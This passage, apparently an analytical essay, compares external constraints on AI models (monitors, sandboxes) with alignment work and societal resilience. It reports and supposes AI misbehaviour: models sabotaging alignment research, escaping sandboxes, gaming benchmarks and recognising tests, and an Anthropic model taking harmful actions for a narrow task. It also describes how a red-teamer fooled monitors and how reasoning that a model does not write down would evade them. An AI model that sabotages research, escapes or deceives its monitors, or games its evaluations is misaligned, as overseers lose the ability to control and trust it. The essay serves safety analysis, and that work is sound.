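They also expect a period in which models can do serious damage but cannot yet defeat every limit. A misaligned model could then sabotage research, including the research meant to align its successors. Catching it would prevent the damage and give researchers a real example to study, so constraints would be valuable in that period even if they eventually stopped working against much stronger systems.

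Constraints are useful against ordinary failures too. If an agent oversteps in one in ten long tasks, and monitoring stops four in five of those cases in time, the rate of unstopped oversteps falls to one in fifty. The company gets this benefit without having to find out whether the agent was scheming, confused or too eager to finish.

### The case for putting alignment first

Leike answers no to the question in his title. People who share his view argue that constraints get harder to maintain as models improve, because a misaligned model would look for ways around them. Alignment researchers contend with training methods and data, which can produce bad results but do not search for flaws in the researchers' plans. Alignment work should therefore remain useful for longer.

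A red team that is weaker than the system cannot establish whether the constraints will hold. Suppose a sandbox has ten flaws and the testers can find eight. Engineers fix those eight, and the testers then find no way out. A system that can find the other two will still escape. More tests by the same people would not help if those two flaws are beyond their ability.

Even constraints that work as intended can't make a model do good work. A misaligned model used for alignment research might write plausible papers that avoid the important problems. Monitoring could stop it from stealing data but might not reveal that it could have done better research. An aligned model would try its best, which is much of the reason for using one.

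Some people also worry that treating models as enemies could teach later models to behave like enemies, because those models train on text about these precautions. This worry is speculative, and developers could reduce the risk with little effort by being honest about why they take precautions, so it seems a poor reason to abandon them.

The more serious objection is that training can work against the researchers too. A company that rewards good behaviour in tests may get a model that has only learned to behave well in tests. This can happen even if the model isn't plotting anything, and the company could mistake the result for success.

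### The case for combining them

Anthropic's account of its own incidents supports using both constraints and alignment work. Anthropic had earlier treated the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, it blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

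Either an external constraint or the model's own restraint could have prevented the harm. A closed network connection would have stopped Opus 4.7 regardless of its inclinations. The internal research model eventually stopped even though nothing blocked it.

A simple calculation also supports combining constraints with work to reduce harmful attempts. Suppose a model attempts something seriously harmful in one run out of 1,000, and its constraints stop 95% of the attempts. Harm then occurs in one run out of 20,000. Halving either the number of attempts or the share that the constraints miss would reduce this to one in 40,000. A developer should therefore work on whichever takes fewer resources to reduce, and switch when that changes. The first improvements to a neglected safeguard usually take the fewest resources, which is a reason to divide effort between the two.

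As with other layered safeguards, the calculation is too optimistic if both layers can fail for the same reason. A model that can hide bad intentions from alignment testers may be equally good at hiding its actions from a monitor. The monitor would then add little, because it would in effect be a second alignment test. Sandboxing the model or withholding permissions would probably add more, since neither requires judging the model's intentions.

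### The case for institutions and resilience

Both kinds of safeguard depend on the company that applies them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of human and organisational change to determine how quickly its effects occur.

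Their position is strongest where a developer's safeguards do not apply. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack whether the attacker used a closed model, an open-weight model or no AI at all. Faster repairs to common software would protect people from careless developers as well as criminals. Hugging Face could not choose OpenAI's sandbox, but it could strengthen its own defences.

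Institutions can also improve developers' safeguards. Cotra argues that bringing the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level will probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally. She thinks regulators and companies are not ready to write such standards, because they lack a common understanding of the current risk and of which safeguards work. On this view, institutions that collect evidence have to be set up before any that enforce rules.

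But resilience takes time to build and has limits. Backups do not help against a new pathogen, and a good public health system might only reduce the number of deaths. An institution also cannot enforce a standard for containing AI agents if engineers do not know how to contain them. Kapoor and his co-authors give a good reason to spend much more on society's defences, but it would be a mistake to fund them by cutting work on constraints or alignment.

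### Whether testers can keep pace

The disagreement between the constraint and alignment camps depends partly on whether testers can stay ahead of the models. METR's June progress report (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of a misaligned model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the company was not monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR thought monitors that also covered those would have caught the researcher almost immediately, and concluded that it would be very hard for current models to disable or fool the monitors.

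This is good evidence that, in early 2026, a skilled person could still find weaknesses in monitoring before the models could exploit them. It also shows that METR's reassurance depended on models needing to write down their reasoning to plan an attack. A model without that need would have had the same advantage as the researcher. Balesni's work on preserving the ability to monitor models was therefore directly relevant to whether these constraints would keep working.

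Testers can make up for some lack of ability with other advantages. A company can give them the source code, private notes, and far more attempts than a model would get. If they still fail, the company has better grounds for confidence. If they succeed, it can remove the advantages one at a time to learn which mattered. But extra information does not guarantee that a person will think of everything a stronger system would.

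Testers also need to know how capable the system is. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June, but did not have enough hard tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from testing alone. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend.

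In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR estimated that month that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If METR's October verdict rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities, it will become harder to repeat as evaluators lose the ability to measure those limits.

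Leike is more hopeful about gradual progress. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as saying, "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". That is reasonable if each model is only slightly stronger than the last and engineers have time to learn from it. Faster progress leaves them less time for both alignment and constraints. The trend in testing still favours the alignment camp's argument, especially against relying on monitors, which have to recognise what a stronger system is doing.

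### Whether alignment is easier to verify

Doubts about red-teaming are a weaker argument for relying on alignment because alignment is also hard to check. Cotra notes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibilities that its models recognise tests more often than it believes and that some misalignment appears only in contexts its researchers have not found.

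Anthropic supports its claims about its models' dispositions with experience from earlier models, work on adversarially designed training, a review of how it trained its current models, and an alignment assessment. Using several kinds of evidence is sensible because they should not all fail for the same reason, but METR found the combined evidence far from adequate. Experience with earlier models is also least useful when a new model behaves differently, which is the case people worry about most.

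Constraints are easier to check in one respect, since an engineer can find out for certain whether a classifier is running, but companies do not always check. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports a gap in Anthropic's classifiers that lasted 11 months and affected exchanges with contractors. Anthropic downgraded its February judgement of the risk when it discovered the gap.

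The episode weakens the claim that constraints are reliable because anyone can test them. But it also shows an advantage of constraints, because once Anthropic looked, it could establish that the filters had been off and count the affected exchanges. A company that discovered hidden misalignment would have much more trouble working out when the misalignment began and which actions it had influenced.

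Constraints are somewhat easier to verify than alignment overall, mainly because people can check simple facts about them. This advantage largely disappears when testing whether a constraint would hold against a highly capable attacker. Testers may fail to think of the right attack, just as testers of alignment may fail to create the situation in which a model behaves badly.

### Which work companies would do anyway

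Where extra money or researchers would be most useful also depends on what AI companies will do without help. Companies have a clear commercial reason to make models follow instructions, since customers quickly notice when an agent doesn't. Companies also want to stop strangers from hijacking a customer's agent. Outsiders who work on these problems may only duplicate work the companies would have paid for.

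Companies have less to gain from looking for rare, severe misalignment or isolating models during research, because customers see neither and both can delay a release. A supporter of alignment can therefore agree that companies do plenty of everyday alignment work and still think they neglect the difficult part. Similarly, among constraints, a filter on a public product gets more commercial attention than a monitor on an internal experiment.

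*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, in which Amodei disputes the idea that Anthropic does only what is profitable. Amodei lists safety measures that he says were commercially very costly, including strong safeguards against biological misuse and support for California's AI safety law. Mowshowitz agrees that these measures had substantial costs, but suspects that in several cases other considerations forced the company to act.

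Calvin criticizes Anthropic's commitments more than its products. He says that in its current scaling policy, the company no longer promises to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about risk, and that its separate compliance framework contains no binding rules on internal deployment. Amodei defends both as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility may well lead to better decisions in unexpected cases, but it also means that outsiders cannot count on Anthropic to do expensive safety work when competition is fiercest.

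Publishing detailed evidence may be the work that companies are least likely to do enough of on their own. Cotra hears from researchers at AI companies who study other developers' reports to learn how they handle alignment training and monitoring, but find too little practical detail. A company that published this detail would help its competitors and expose its own failures, while much of the benefit would go to others. Outside funding is useful whichever camp is right, because both need to know which safeguards have failed and why. But funders cannot buy access to a company's records, so regulators may have to require it.
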